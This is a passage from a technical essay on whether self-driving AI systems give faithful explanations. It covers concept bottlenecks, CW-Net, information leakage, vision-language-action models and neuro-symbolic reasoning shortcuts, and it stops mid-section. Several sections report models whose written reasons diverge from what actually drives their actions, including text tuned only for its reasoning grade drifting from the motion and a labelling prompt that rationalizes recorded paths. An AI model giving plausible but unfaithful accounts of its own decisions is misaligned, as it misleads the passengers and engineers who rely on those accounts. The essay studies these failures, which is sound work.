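| $\lambda$ | Actions | Left turns only | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.675 | 0.419 | none |
| 0.01 | 0.696 | 0.504 | 0.329 |
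| 0.1 | 0.709 | 0.562 | 0.371 |
| 1 | 0.734 | 0.630 | 0.422 |

Learning to explain made the network better at choosing actions, especially turns, which are rare in the data. Xu and colleagues think this is because "slow down, the light is red" is easier to learn from than "slow down" alone. The explanations were much less accurate than the actions. When all 21 explanation labels count equally, their F1 score was 0.208, which suggests that the network did badly on the rarer labels.

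An explanation from this network can be right about the scene and still have played no part in the action. If $h(x)$ stands for the shared features of image $x$, the two outputs are

$$\text{action} = f_A(h(x)), \qquad \text{explanation} = f_E(h(x)).$$

Neither the action layer nor the explanation layer takes the other's output as input, so the action would stay the same if an engineer overwrote the red-light score with 0. Suppose the light is red and a lorry ahead is braking. The explanation layer may have learned to respond to the light, and the action layer to the lorry's brake lights. The explanation "Stopping because the light is red" would then be plausible but not faithful. The design also allows the network to output "move forward" together with "traffic light is red".

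A test by Xu and colleagues suggests that the actions and explanations relied on different information. When the model used only the scene summary, without the selected objects, its F1 score for actions fell from 0.734 to 0.704, while its score for explanations fell only from 0.422 to 0.419. The actions apparently depended on details of individual objects that the explanations didn't require. This doesn't prove that any particular explanation was unfaithful. Training with explanation labels did improve the actions, but that only shows that the labels led to better shared features, not that the explanations were faithful.

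### Introspective explanations and rationalizations

In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) distinguish introspective explanations, which are based on the system's internal state, from rationalizations, which justify the behaviour afterwards, from the outside. They think rationalizations may help people accept self-driving cars, but are less helpful to someone who wants to predict what the car will do next.

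Their system has a controller network, which gives each region of the video frame a weight (its attention map) and then calculates the acceleration and the change of course. A second network writes a sentence, using the video and the controller's output. Kim and colleagues built three versions, which differ in how closely the second network has to look where the controller looked. In the loosely tied version, it has its own attention map $\alpha^j$ but pays a penalty for departing from the controller's map $\alpha^c$,

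$$\lambda_a \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}(\alpha^c_t \,\|\, \alpha^j_t),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two maps are at time $t$. Three human judges then rated explanations for 250 stretches of video, and an explanation passed if at least two of them called it correct:

| Version | Attention map of the sentence writer | Rated correct |
|---|---|---|
| Introspective, closely tied | The controller's own map | 62.4% |
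| Introspective, loosely tied | Its own map, with the penalty | 66.0% |
| Rationalization | Its own map, without the penalty | 64.0% |

Only nine explanations separate the best version from the worst, so the ranking means little. The version most closely tied to the controller was not rated higher for it. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller also attends to places where a stop sign could be, and that this interferes with generating the sentences. The judges rated only whether a sentence suited the video, and as Jacovi and Goldberg warned, such ratings measure plausibility. In one video, the controller was attending to a slow car in front. The introspective versions' explanations mentioned that car, while the rationalization was that the car was turning right.

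An attention map is also a loose constraint, because a red light and a pedestrian can lie in the same region and the map does not show which of them mattered. Kim and colleagues add that a region with a high weight may have no effect on the controller unless a further filter has checked it. The model that writes the sentences was trained on crowd workers' explanations in BDD-X, which were themselves rationalizations. Even in the introspective versions, the system selects the car's motion before it generates the sentence.

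### Computing the action from the concepts

A concept bottleneck model puts the concepts in the path of the decision. One part of the network, $g$, turns the image into concept scores, and another part, $f$, computes the action from those scores and nothing else:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}).$$

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to train such a model. Engineers can train the two parts independently on true labels, train $g$ first and then $f$ on its output, or train both together with the loss $\lambda\mathcal{L}_c + \mathcal{L}_y$, which adds the errors on the concepts to the errors on the final answer. This loss is almost the same as the one for BDD-OIA, but here the action layer receives only the concepts as input.

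At the junction in the rain, the scores were 0.40 for a red light, 0.40 for a pedestrian and 0.30 for another obstacle. Suppose (with invented weights) that the final layer has learned to compute

$$P(\text{stop}) = \sigma(3 \times 0.40 + 3 \times 0.40 + 2.5 \times 0.30 - 1.5) = \sigma(1.65) \approx 0.84,$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The car stops, and weak warnings add up without anyone having written a rule. An engineer can now overwrite a score and watch the result. With the red light set to 0, $P(\text{stop})$ is 0.61 and the car still stops. With the pedestrian set to 0 as well, it is 0.32 and the car goes. "Stopping because the light may be red or someone may be on the crossing" is therefore a fair account of this calculation, and "because the light is red" is not.

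Changing a concept in this way is called an intervention. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) treats interventions as a practical test of whether a model uses its concepts as an expert would. Interventions also let people correct the model while it is running. A radiologist who sees bone spurs on an X-ray can set that concept by hand, and the model updates its diagnosis. A safety driver could in principle correct a misread traffic light the same way.

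### CW-Net

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, tried this design on a real robotaxi. Their Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, came from MIT and the driving company Motional, and Nature published a later version of the work in September 2026. They didn't build a new planner. They took a neural planner that Motional already had and replaced its last layer, so that a decision now takes these steps:

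1. The remaining layers of the old planner turn the scene into internal features, as before.
2. A concept classifier turns the features into scores for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist".
3. A new reward layer uses the concept scores to rate the possible trajectories.
4. The system outputs a trajectory, and the display shows the concept scores to the person in the driver's seat.

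According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained the classifier on 130 million labelled examples of driving scenes. They also designed CW-Net to mimic the original planner's decisions, which it did, changing the driving scores by less than 1%. This is strong evidence, at least for this planner, that an intermediate step need not worsen performance. Momchil Tomov of Motional, one of the researchers, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that the planner was an earlier, experimental one with "notable gaps".

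Tomov calls the explanations "causally faithful" because the final stage acts only on the concepts. If the planner brakes, some concept score led it to brake. This seems true of how the main version of CW-Net is connected, but it doesn't guarantee that a concept matches its label.

The labels were often wrong. In the preprint, the classifier found 77% of the concepts that were present (its recall), but only 23% of the concepts it reported were present (its precision). The F1 score was 0.31, and for bicycles it was 0.00.

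Some of these errors may be useful. If the planner's features represent a stopped vehicle where the road is empty, a classifier that reports one is correctly describing what the planner represents. This lowers the measured precision, although it is what a safety driver needs to know. Other errors must be the classifier's own, and since the reward layer acts on its scores, those can affect the driving as well. The overall figures combine both kinds of error.

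It is still odd that the car drove almost as well as before using concepts that were so often wrong. One possible reason is that the reward layer receives graded scores. A false "stopped vehicle" at 0.55 and a real one at 0.95 both count as detections in calculating precision, but the reward layer can treat them differently. Another possibility is that the scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named for.

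### Three cases on the road

In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed that the cone was the cause. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle, which did not exist. Tomov attributes this phantom vehicle to the planner's training data. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone, which is good evidence that the driver was wrong. The evidence for the phantom vehicle comes from the display and the wiring. The researchers could have confirmed it by setting the "stopped vehicle" score to 0 and checking whether the car drove on.

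The cyclist case is more worrying. The car stopped every time it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver reasonably concluded it was stopping for the cyclist. But the cyclist score on the display stayed low. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* explains that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured the experimental planner to use that information. The planner chose trajectories that would have caused a collision, and a backup braking system overrode them. The driver became more cautious around the cyclist before anyone knew the full cause.

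The display was valuable here because it did not show a high score for bicycles. It could not show the real reason for the stop, because the backup system was outside CW-Net. The driver also could not be sure what the low score meant. The bicycle classifier had an F1 score of 0.00, so it would presumably give a low score whether the planner had no information about cyclists or had some that the classifier failed to detect. Only the later analysis settled which was true, so a low score is best treated as a reason to investigate.

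A third case, involving parked cars, is weaker evidence for the faithfulness claim. According to a footnote in the preprint, the car was using a parallel variant of CW-Net, in which the concepts do not feed into the decision. The driver may still have learned something true about the planner from the display, but its explanations had the same standing as those of the BDD-OIA network.

### Whether the concepts help people predict the car

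Kenny and colleagues also ran an online study with 120 participants to measure how strongly people believed a mistaken account of the car's behaviour. Average agreement with that account was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them, so the explanations weakened the false belief considerably but did not remove it.

The Nature version reports different studies, which The Rundown describes. One involved nine Motional experts and 30 other people. Another analysed results from 99 participants and compared the concept explanations with information about speed and steering, which is a fairer test than comparing them with nothing. In both, the explanations helped people predict what the car would do, and in the larger study they also helped people predict surprising events. That study used recordings of human driving on public roads, so it doesn't show how people would react with the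 planner in control.

Predicting a car's behavior helps a safety driver only if there is time to act on the prediction. Nobody has yet shown that CW-Net reduces crashes. The researchers call it a proof of concept, tested with one type of planner in a limited number of situations, and say drivers needed time to make sense of the probabilities on the display.

### What a concept score can hide

The main objection to this approach is leakage, which occurs when a concept's score carries information that does not belong to the concept. Training encourages leakage because extra information in the scores helps the final layer choose the right action.

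Suppose a car must stop if the light is red or someone is on the crossing, and that a network has learned these scores for "the light is red" (invented for the example):

| Scene | Is the light red? | Score | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | Yes | 0.90 | Stop |
| Green light, pedestrian crossing | No | 0.45 | Stop |
| Green light, empty crossing | No | 0.05 | Go |

With a threshold of 0.5, the red-light concept has perfect accuracy. But the final layer receives the score itself and can learn that anything above 0.3 means "stop". The red-light score then also serves as a score for stopping. If the car stopped for a pedestrian, a passenger would read on the display that the light may be red. An engineer who noticed the green light and corrected the score to 0 would also delete the information about the pedestrian, and the car might drive on.

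Parisini and colleagues define leakage with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. Information about the task has leaked into a concept if

$$I(\hat{C}; Y) > I(C; Y),$$

meaning that the learned score $\hat{C}$ reveals more about the correct answer $Y$ than the true concept $C$ does. If the light is red half the time and, independently, someone is crossing half the time, then the true colour of the light gives 0.31 bits of information about whether to stop. The leaky score settles the question completely, which is worth 0.81 bits.

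One test of this kind used two concepts and an answer that was true if either concept was true. When training put little weight on getting the concepts right, the scores for one concept resembled the answer more than the concept itself.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to notice because it does not make the model perform worse. It proposes training one simple predictor on the true concept labels and another on the model's concept scores. If the scores predict the answer better than the true labels do, they must contain information the labels lack.

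*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a more drastic test. The researchers shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels were unrelated to the pictures, and trained each model again. A model that decides only through its concepts should then do no better than guessing. On photographs of everyday objects, models that pass on each concept as a plain yes or no did fall to about chance level. But a model whose final layer reads continuous concept scores identified the objects almost as accurately as it had with the right labels, even though its concepts were now meaningless.

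This result is directly relevant to CW-Net because its reward layer also works from concept scores. A CW-Net trained on shuffled labels should drive badly. If it still drove well, the scores would still cause its actions, but the words on the display would be nearly worthless as reasons for them.

### Replies to the leakage objection

The simplest way to prevent leakage is to train the two parts separately and pass on only a yes or a no for each concept. By Parisini and colleagues' definition, such a model cannot leak. But this requires a threshold again, which would turn all three scores at the rainy junction into "no".

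MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* describes another method, which allows the model only five concepts for each prediction. The concepts come from features the model has already learned, and a language model then describes them in words. In tests on bird species and skin lesions, the method was more accurate than other concept bottleneck models but less accurate than ordinary networks. The researchers consider leakage a problem they have yet to solve.

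Espinosa Zarlenga disputes that leakage is always a fault. A model without leakage can only be accurate if its concepts are complete, in the sense that

$$I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0,$$

so that someone who knew all the concepts would learn nothing more about the right answer from the image. Real lists of concepts are almost never complete. In an experiment with bird photographs, models that limited leakage suffered more when concepts were missing from the list. The same would happen on the road, where none of BDD-OIA's 21 labels covers a police officer waving traffic through a red light. A network that may not leak has no way to take the officer into account, and one that may leak can at least learn to respond.

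Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when the model stays accurate and still responds properly to corrections, and proposes encouraging this by training the model to give the right answer when every concept has its true value. In the example above, this would stop the final layer from relying on the red-light score alone. With that score corrected to 0 and the pedestrian score set to 1, the car would have to stop.

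This is a good reply for anyone who mainly wants a safe car with adjustable concepts, but it is less convincing as a defence of the explanations. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that no concept model with an incomplete list can fully explain its predictions, whether or not it leaks. That is true, but leakage can also give a passenger a false explanation. In a model that doesn't leak, the police officer has no effect on the decision, so the passenger gets an accurate explanation of a bad decision. If the model leaks, the officer's presence may shift the score for "traffic light is green", which the model then gives as its reason.

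Leakage is also separate from whether a concept has the right meaning, because a model can learn a reasoning shortcut even when its final layer receives only a yes or a no.

### Imprecise concepts as reasons

Even without leakage, a concept is a poor reason to give a passenger if it is absent three out of four times that the display reports it. Supporters of CW-Net can reply that the display is for safety drivers and engineers, who use it to form a theory and then test it, as the researchers did with the traffic cone. They can also reply that people predicted the car's behavior better with these imperfect concepts than without them. Both replies are reasonable, but neither applies to a passenger who reads a single sentence and cannot check it.

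Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, measured what wrong explanations do to passengers. They showed 232 people videos of a simulated self-driving car, with explanations on the dashboard and in a synthetic voice. Each person saw nine situations three times. The car drove identically and correctly each time, and only the explanation changed. These were the average ratings from 0 to 10, with an example for a car that brakes for a pedestrian:

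| Explanation | Example | Satisfaction with the explanation | Comfort relying on the car | Confidence in its driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." | 6.38 | 4.59 | 5.16 |
| Wrong reason | "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road." | 3.13 | 3.48 | 3.68 |
| Wrong action and reason | "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road." | 2.20 | 2.71 | 2.84 |

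People's confidence in the driving fell by about a point and a half when the car gave a wrong reason, even though the driving itself was the same. An imprecise concept classifier could easily confuse a pedestrian with a cyclist, and here that mistake made people much less confident in the car even though it was right to brake. The participants were young, with an average age of 23.6, and they saw the accurate and inaccurate versions of the same scene, which probably made the errors more noticeable.

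The passengers could also see the road, so they could catch an explanation only when it was wrong about the scene. A system that outputs its explanations alongside the action could therefore score well in such a study even if the explanations weren't faithful. CW-Net would score worse for reporting a vehicle on an empty road, but passengers would be right to lose confidence in a planner that brakes for vehicles that aren't there.

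## The view that a language model should reason in words before it acts

A rulebook or a list of concepts covers a police officer waving traffic through a red light only if someone included that case. A language model has learned about police officers, burst water mains and escaped horses from text, so it can describe such scenes without a predicate for each one. Supporters of this view want the model to write down what matters in the scene and what the car should do before it produces the motion.

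Proponents of this view use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a single network that takes in images and text and outputs text and driving motion. NVIDIA argues for this design in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). Networks that copy human driving do badly in rare and dangerous situations because there are few recordings of them to copy. Written reasoning might let a model consider alternatives before choosing one. It would also give engineers something to check while the car drives, and training could reward good reasoning as well as good driving.

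At the junction in the rain, a VLA might write, "The light is hard to make out and someone may be stepping off the kerb, so slow down and prepare to stop," without outputting a score of 0.40 for anything. A passenger would probably prefer this to joined explanation fields. How the network connects the text to the motion determines whether the text is also the reason the car slows down.

In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 130 reasoning methods for self-driving cars and found that this connection is the main weakness of reasoning in language. The main strength of reasoning in language is that people can read the text and correct it during training. But words describe geometry and motion only indirectly. The words "rubbish bin" and "stalled car" have little in common, although a car has to avoid both objects. Tang and colleagues also warn that text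 can look like reasoning when a separate part of the network has produced the action.

### From images to words to motion

Alpamayo-R1 treats driving as the continuation of a sequence: camera images, the car's recent motion, reasoning, future path. Each part can depend on everything before it. On the road, the model works as follows:

1. An encoder converts images from two front cameras into tokens, the units that a language model processes. The model reads these together with the car's recent motion and a prompt. In Alpamayo 1, a model from the same family, the prompt asks for the reasoning first and the trajectory second, according to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026).
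2. The language model writes its reasoning one token at a time, using about 40 tokens.
3. A smaller network, the action expert, produces 64 pairs of numbers, each giving the acceleration and the curvature of the path for a tenth of a second.
4. A simple physical model of the car converts these numbers into a path.

The action expert uses flow matching, a method that starts from random numbers and refines them over five to ten steps. At each step it updates the planned motion $a$ by

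$$a \leftarrow a + \delta\, v(a, o, r),$$

where $o$ stands for the images and recent motion, $r$ is the reasoning text, $v$ is the correction that the network has learned to make, and $\delta$ is the step size. During training, the language model also learns to output the motion itself as 128 tokens, which ties words and motion together in one sequence. Generating those tokens one by one would be too slow on the road. With flow matching, the whole process takes 99 milliseconds on NVIDIA's test hardware, 70 of them for the reasoning. It would take 312 milliseconds with motion tokens, and a version without reasoning takes 29.

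The correction $v$ depends on $o$ as well as $r$. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert has access to the language model's stored internal state for the whole sequence, including the images. Unlike the final layer of a concept bottleneck, which receives only the concepts, the action expert could therefore learn to drive from the images and ignore the text. *VLADriveBench* (2026) tests for this by replacing the text and checking whether the path changes.

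### How much the reasoning helps

NVIDIA compared Alpamayo-R1 with the same network trained on paths alone. Each model proposed six paths per scene, and the researchers measured the distance between the human driver's path and the closest of the six. With reasoning, the average distance fell from 0.99 metres to 0.87 in difficult scenes and from 0.83 to 0.79 in the ordinary test scenes, which fits the claim that reasoning matters most in unusual situations.

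The researchers also let the models drive in 75 difficult simulated scenarios. The share of scenarios in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. The rate of close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%. NVIDIA reports this as a 25% reduction, but the margins of error were two to three percentage points, so it is hardly evidence of an improvement.

Training on reasoning text did not ensure that the car did what the text described. One model wrote that it would stop at a stop sign and then continue, but its planned path stopped halfway and never resumed. NVIDIA therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. One reward came from another AI model, which graded the reasoning from 0 to 5 against a reference text. For a second reward, a program worked out from the text what the car was supposed to do and checked whether the planned speed and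 steering matched. A third penalized unsafe paths. These are the results for a small version of the model:

| Rewards | Reasoning grade | Text matches motion | Average path error (m) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 | 6.9% |
| Reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and matching | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 | 6.2% |
| All three | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 | 3.7% |

When the researchers rewarded only the reasoning, the text improved but matched the car's motion less often. Anyone judging the model by its explanations would have thought it had improved. The second reward corrected this, but it checks only the stated action, not the stated reason. If the car stops for a pedestrian and the text reads "stopping because the light is red", the program still counts a match. A score of 0.85 therefore means that the car's action usually matches the one stated in the text,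 which is useful but doesn't measure faithfulness.

### Reasons inferred from what the car did next

Like the explanations in BDD-X, the text that VLAs learn from usually comes from people or models that infer a driver's reasons from a recording. NVIDIA's researchers found poor explanations in earlier datasets. Some were vague, such as advice to be cautious. Others mentioned irrelevant facts, such as sunny weather, or events that had not yet happened when the driver acted.

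For its own dataset of 700,000 video segments, NVIDIA picked moments about half a second before the car changed its behaviour. Annotators first watched the preceding two seconds and listed anything that might affect the driver's decision. They then watched the next six seconds, chose the driver's decision from a fixed list, and wrote an explanation using only causes from the first step. Models such as GPT-5 labelled most of the segments in a similar way. This method keeps later events from being cited as causes, but the explanations are still written after the driver's action is known.

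*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) relied even more on the outcome. Its dataset has 20,000 clips of difficult situations from Motional's cars, including work zones and people directing traffic by hand. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the explanations, using a prompt that gave the recorded future path priority over all other evidence. If the images or traffic signals seemed to contradict the path, the model had to interpret the scene in a way that justified the path. For example, if a driver rolled through a light that had just turned red, the prompt would push the model towards an explanation in which driving on was right. Human experts reviewed every draft and corrected mistakes. They agreed with about 85% of the explanations of decisions before correction.

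The researchers acknowledge that such labels are based on what the car did, not on "the driver's internal reasoning", and that hindsight may bias the labels. They would take a high score on their benchmark to mean that a model agrees with a checked explanation, not that it has found the cause of a decision.

A model trained on such labels may become very good at writing plausible reasons without learning to describe its own calculation. But the labels can still make it drive better. Huang and colleagues trained a VLA on their data with and without the reasoning text, and scored its paths from 0 to 100 for safety, progress, comfort and similarity to the human driver. Training with the text raised the score from 64.98 to 73.09, even though the model wrote no text during the test. The path planner received only the model's internal state for the images and the prompt, so the benefit must have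 come from better internal features.

A version trained to write its reasoning first and use it to plan scored 70.23, compared with 70.91 for a model that had learned from the same kind of labels but wrote nothing. Writing the reasoning also increased the time per plan from 0.2 to 1.7 seconds. In this experiment, models benefited from learning from reasons but not from writing them down before acting.

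That also weakens the evidence from Alpamayo-R1. NVIDIA compared a model trained on reasoning text with one that was not, so the better paths may come from the training rather than from the words the model writes on the road. Tang and colleagues suggest that text may be most useful as a scaffold during training. A carmaker could accept this and switch the text off, but passengers would then lose the explanation. If the text stayed on, they would get an explanation that the car did not need in order to drive.

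### Neuro-Symbolic Drive: reasons from a planner's record

*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* takes its reasons from rule-based planners, programs that record the reasons for their actions. The researchers used three of them in simulation. IDM follows the car in front at a safe distance. IDM-MOBIL adds rules for changing lanes. PDM-Closed proposes several paths, rejects those that fail a safety check, scores the rest and follows the best one.

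As each planner drove, the researchers recorded the constraints in force, the candidates it rejected and its final choice, without altering its calculations. No planner was best everywhere, so for each type of scenario they used the record of the planner that drove it best. They discarded runs in which the car collided, left the road or failed to finish its path.

The planners use different internal variables, so a converter turns each record into text with four parts. For a car approaching a crossing, the text might look like this (the wording is invented):

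- **Scene:** approaching a junction at 30 km/h, route straight ahead.
- **Constraint:** a pedestrian is on the crossing, 14 metres ahead.
- **Candidates:** keeping speed and slowing gently both fail the safety check; braking to a stop passes.
- **Decision:** stop before the crossing.

A concise version of the text states what the planner decided. A detailed version also explains step by step how it reached that decision and why it rejected the alternatives. The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, to take camera images, the car's recent motion and its route as input and output the text followed by the planner's path. The dataset had 77,558 examples from 520 scenarios.

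The table shows the average distance from the planner's path over three seconds (presumably in metres) and the miss rate, which is the share of paths whose error exceeded a set limit:

| Cameras | Training text | Three-second error | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | None | 0.47 | 8.30% |
| Three | Concise | 0.28 | 6.90% |
| Three | Detailed | 0.26 | 6.40% |
| Eight | None | 0.54 | 10.13% |
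| Eight | Concise | 0.27 | 6.50% |
| Eight | Detailed | 0.26 | 5.99% |

The text roughly halved the error, and most of the improvement came from the concise version. Without text, the model did worse with eight cameras than with three, and the text removed this difference. The choice of planner also mattered, because an accurate record of a bad decision is still bad training material. With three cameras and detailed text, a model that learned only from PDM-Closed had an error of 0.40, while one that learned only from IDM-MOBIL, which cannot handle many turns and junctions, had an error of 3.60.

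These are good results for imitating a planner in simulation, but the model never drove a real or simulated car. The main experiments also lack a version trained on explanations that someone inferred afterwards for the same paths, so they show that the text helped, but not that it helped because it was a true record.

### Why the planner's record may not be the model's

The paper describes the reasoning as coupled to the motion "by construction", which is true of the training data. The planner computes a path $y$ and a record $z$ from the scene $x$, and the converter turns the record into the text $r$, so the text describes what determined the path.

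The model that learns from these data makes a different calculation. It generates the text from the scene, and then the path from the scene and the text:

$$p(r, y \mid x) = p(r \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, r).$$

Training rewards the model for producing the right text and the right path, but does not require it to use the text to find the path. If the scene $x$ alone determines the planner's path $y$, a model can fit the data perfectly while ignoring the text $r$, with $p(y \mid x, r) = p(y \mid x)$.

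The text and the motion could then respond to different things, as they could in the BDD-OIA network. The model might write "a pedestrian is on the crossing" but slow down because of the brake lights ahead. Both its text and its path would match the planner's. But if there were no car ahead, it might write the same sentence and continue without slowing down.

The model may well use the text, since a written constraint conveniently summarizes a complicated image. The lower errors are consistent with this, but equally consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that learning to write reasons improves a model's internal features even if the text has no effect on the path.

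The text can also be wrong for a simpler reason: the model has to estimate positions from images, while the planner gets exact positions from the simulator. If the model misses the pedestrian, it may write that the crossing is clear, in the same confident style as the planner's record.

### A fixed vocabulary of reasons and actions

In *XCoT-VLA* (2026), engineers at the carmaker XPeng argue that free text is a poor way to control a car because it is slow to generate and full of details that do not affect the car's motion. Their model instead writes two to six tokens from a fixed vocabulary. For a right turn with a pedestrian nearby, it might output `RIGHT_TURN_PREPARE`, `DECELERATE` and `HAZARD_YIELD`. The part that plans the path can use both these tokens and the images.

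The training labels are again created afterwards, from recordings. A program identifies what the car did, several vision-language models generate possible reasons for it, and the system keeps the reason with the most agreement across their outputs. It then converts the reason and the action into tokens. XPeng used about 3.6 million samples, including 200,000 that people labelled.

The engineers compared four versions of the model on recorded drives and measured errors along the road separately from errors to the side. "Compact labels" are short tokens, like XPeng's, that do not pair reasons with actions.

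| Reasoning | All scenes: average error along the road (m) | All scenes: sideways error after 6 s (m) | Lane changes: sideways error after 6 s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.65 | 0.74 | 1.62 |
| Long text | 1.44 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Compact labels | 1.37 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Reason and action tokens | 1.32 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

In lane changes, every kind of reasoning cut the sideways error by more than half, and the choice between them made much less difference. A lane change often depends on the route, which a single token can express. XPeng's tokens were still the most accurate throughout, and far faster. The engineers allow 83 milliseconds per plan and estimate that six tokens take 39 to 66 milliseconds, depending on input length, while a text of 80 tokens takes about 280 to 310. They have not yet reported results for an optional stage of reinforcement learning, or tested whether the model drives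 more safely when it controls the car.

An engineer could attach an explanation to each token in the fixed vocabulary, as to a rule, so that `RED_LIGHT_HOLD` would produce "Stopping for a red light." XPeng does not do this, but it would prevent the car from mentioning an object for which no one had written a sentence. However, `HAZARD_YIELD` does not identify the hazard, and `DECELERATE` gives no reason. The fixed vocabulary also gives up the ability that was the original argument for language models. Without a token for an officer directing traffic, the model cannot name the officer, although the images may still affect the path.

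### Rewards from traffic rules

Human drivers break rules, and a model that copies them learns to do the same. Dagda and colleagues therefore used written rules to correct a VLA during training. They first trained it to copy an automated driver in the CARLA simulator, then rewarded it for passing three checks drawn from the UK Highway Code:

- The car's speed must not exceed the lowest of the speeds that suit the road layout, other road users, the weather and the visibility.
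- Its distance from the vehicle ahead must be at least the normal stopping distance, multiplied by the largest of several factors for conditions such as a wet road.
- It must begin to slow down when a pedestrian or cyclist has priority in certain situations, for example at a zebra crossing.

For each training image, the system samples four combinations of throttle and steering and predicts where each would take the car over a short time. An action $a$ then earns the reward

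$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} s_k(a) + 0.05\,\frac{n_{\text{pass}}}{n} - \lVert a - a^*\rVert^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of rules that apply, $s_k$ is 1 if the action obeys rule $k$ and −1 if it breaks it, $n_{\text{pass}}$ is the number of rules obeyed, and $a^*$ is what the automated driver did. Training makes the actions with above-average rewards more likely.

With the best of three training methods, the share of checks passed rose from 92.9% to 97.6% on about 3,600 test images. The average score for giving way rose from the lowest possible, −1, where the model failed to slow down every time someone had priority, to the highest, 1, where it never failed. On icy roads, compliance with the speed rule rose from 43.6% to 100%. The score for keeping a safe distance rose only from 0.75 to 0.80, perhaps because the distance depends on what the other vehicles do.

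It is less clear that each rule produced the behaviour it describes. Violations of the priority rule rose from 0% to 6.1% when the researchers left that rule out of the reward, but they also rose to 5.4% when only the speed rule was missing and to 4.4% when only the distance rule was. The model trained with the best method also braked more often than the others, which makes all three checks easier to pass. The tests used recorded simulator data, so they cannot show whether the extra braking would cause other problems in traffic.

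This training does not change the model's explanations, because the VLA, like the BDD-OIA network, has separate outputs for action and text, and the reward applies only to the action. The model learned to write the explanations in the first stage, when it was trained to describe nearby pedestrians and say what the car should do about them. At that point it could have written that the car should brake for a pedestrian while outputting an action that did not slow the car. Dagda and colleagues evaluated only the actions, so they do not report how often this happened.

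## Whether the predicates mean what their names say

A reasoning engine can apply its rules correctly, print the right explanation field and still give a false reason. The explanation "Stopping because the traffic light is red" depends on a predicate that an engineer named "the light is red". If the network behind that predicate also responds to pedestrians, the engine will print this explanation when someone crosses in front of the car, even if the light is green. The justification tree won't show the error, because it is built from the predicates on the assumption that their names are accurate.

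*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* suggests why engineers overlook this. In an ordinary logic program, the programmer decides what each symbol stands for, so names and meanings agree. But when a network learns its predicates from driving actions alone, the name is only a label on one of its outputs. An engineer could prove that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true without proving that it stops for actual pedestrians.

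At the junction in the rain, the network gave a score of 0.40 to a red light and 0.40 to a pedestrian. If both scores came from the dark figure at the kerb, the engine counted the same evidence twice, and the probability of having to stop should be 0.58 instead of 0.748. A passenger who reads that the light may be red would also learn nothing about the light, because that score came from the figure.

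Supporters of rules reply that engineers can avoid this problem by training the detectors on labelled pedestrians and traffic lights. Whether that is enough depends on what goes wrong without labels and on how good the labels are.

### What counts as a reasoning shortcut

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* defines a reasoning shortcut by two conditions:

$$\mathcal{L}(p_\theta) = \max_{\theta'} \mathcal{L}(p_{\theta'}) \quad\text{and}\quad p_\theta(C \mid X) \neq p^*(G \mid X).$$

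The network gives the training actions the highest log-likelihood $\mathcal{L}$ any network can achieve, but the predicates $C$ it finds in an image $X$ differ from the true predicates $G$.

The condition on $\mathcal{L}$ separates shortcuts from ordinary mistakes. If a network fails to recognize red lights at night, it will sometimes output the wrong action, and more training can correct it. A network with a shortcut already outputs the right actions on the training data, so training has no errors to correct, and testing its actions on similar roads will not reveal the fault.

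The same paper shows how to count the possible shortcuts. Think of the network as a map $\alpha$ that translates each true scene $g$ into a combination of predicates, and let $\beta$ be the rules, which turn a combination into an action. The number of maps that produce perfect actions is

$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\bigl\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\ \text{for every training scene } g\bigr\}.$$

The formula counts the possible maps from true scenes to predicates for which the rules always give the action that the true scene calls for. One of these is the intended map, and the others are shortcuts. The formula assumes that each image determines which predicates are true and that the rules always give exactly one answer.

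If the training data contain every combination of predicates and the network can learn any map, the sum has a simple form, which Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, derive:

$$\prod_y n_y^{\,n_y},$$

where $n_y$ is the number of combinations that lead to action $y$.

### Twenty-seven ways to drive perfectly

Take two predicates, red light and pedestrian, and the rule that the car stops if either is true and goes otherwise. There are four scenes. Only "neither" leads to "go", so the network must translate that scene correctly. The other three all lead to "stop", and the network may translate each of them into any of the three. This gives $1 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ maps with perfect actions, of which 26 are shortcuts. The table shows the intended map and two of the shortcuts:

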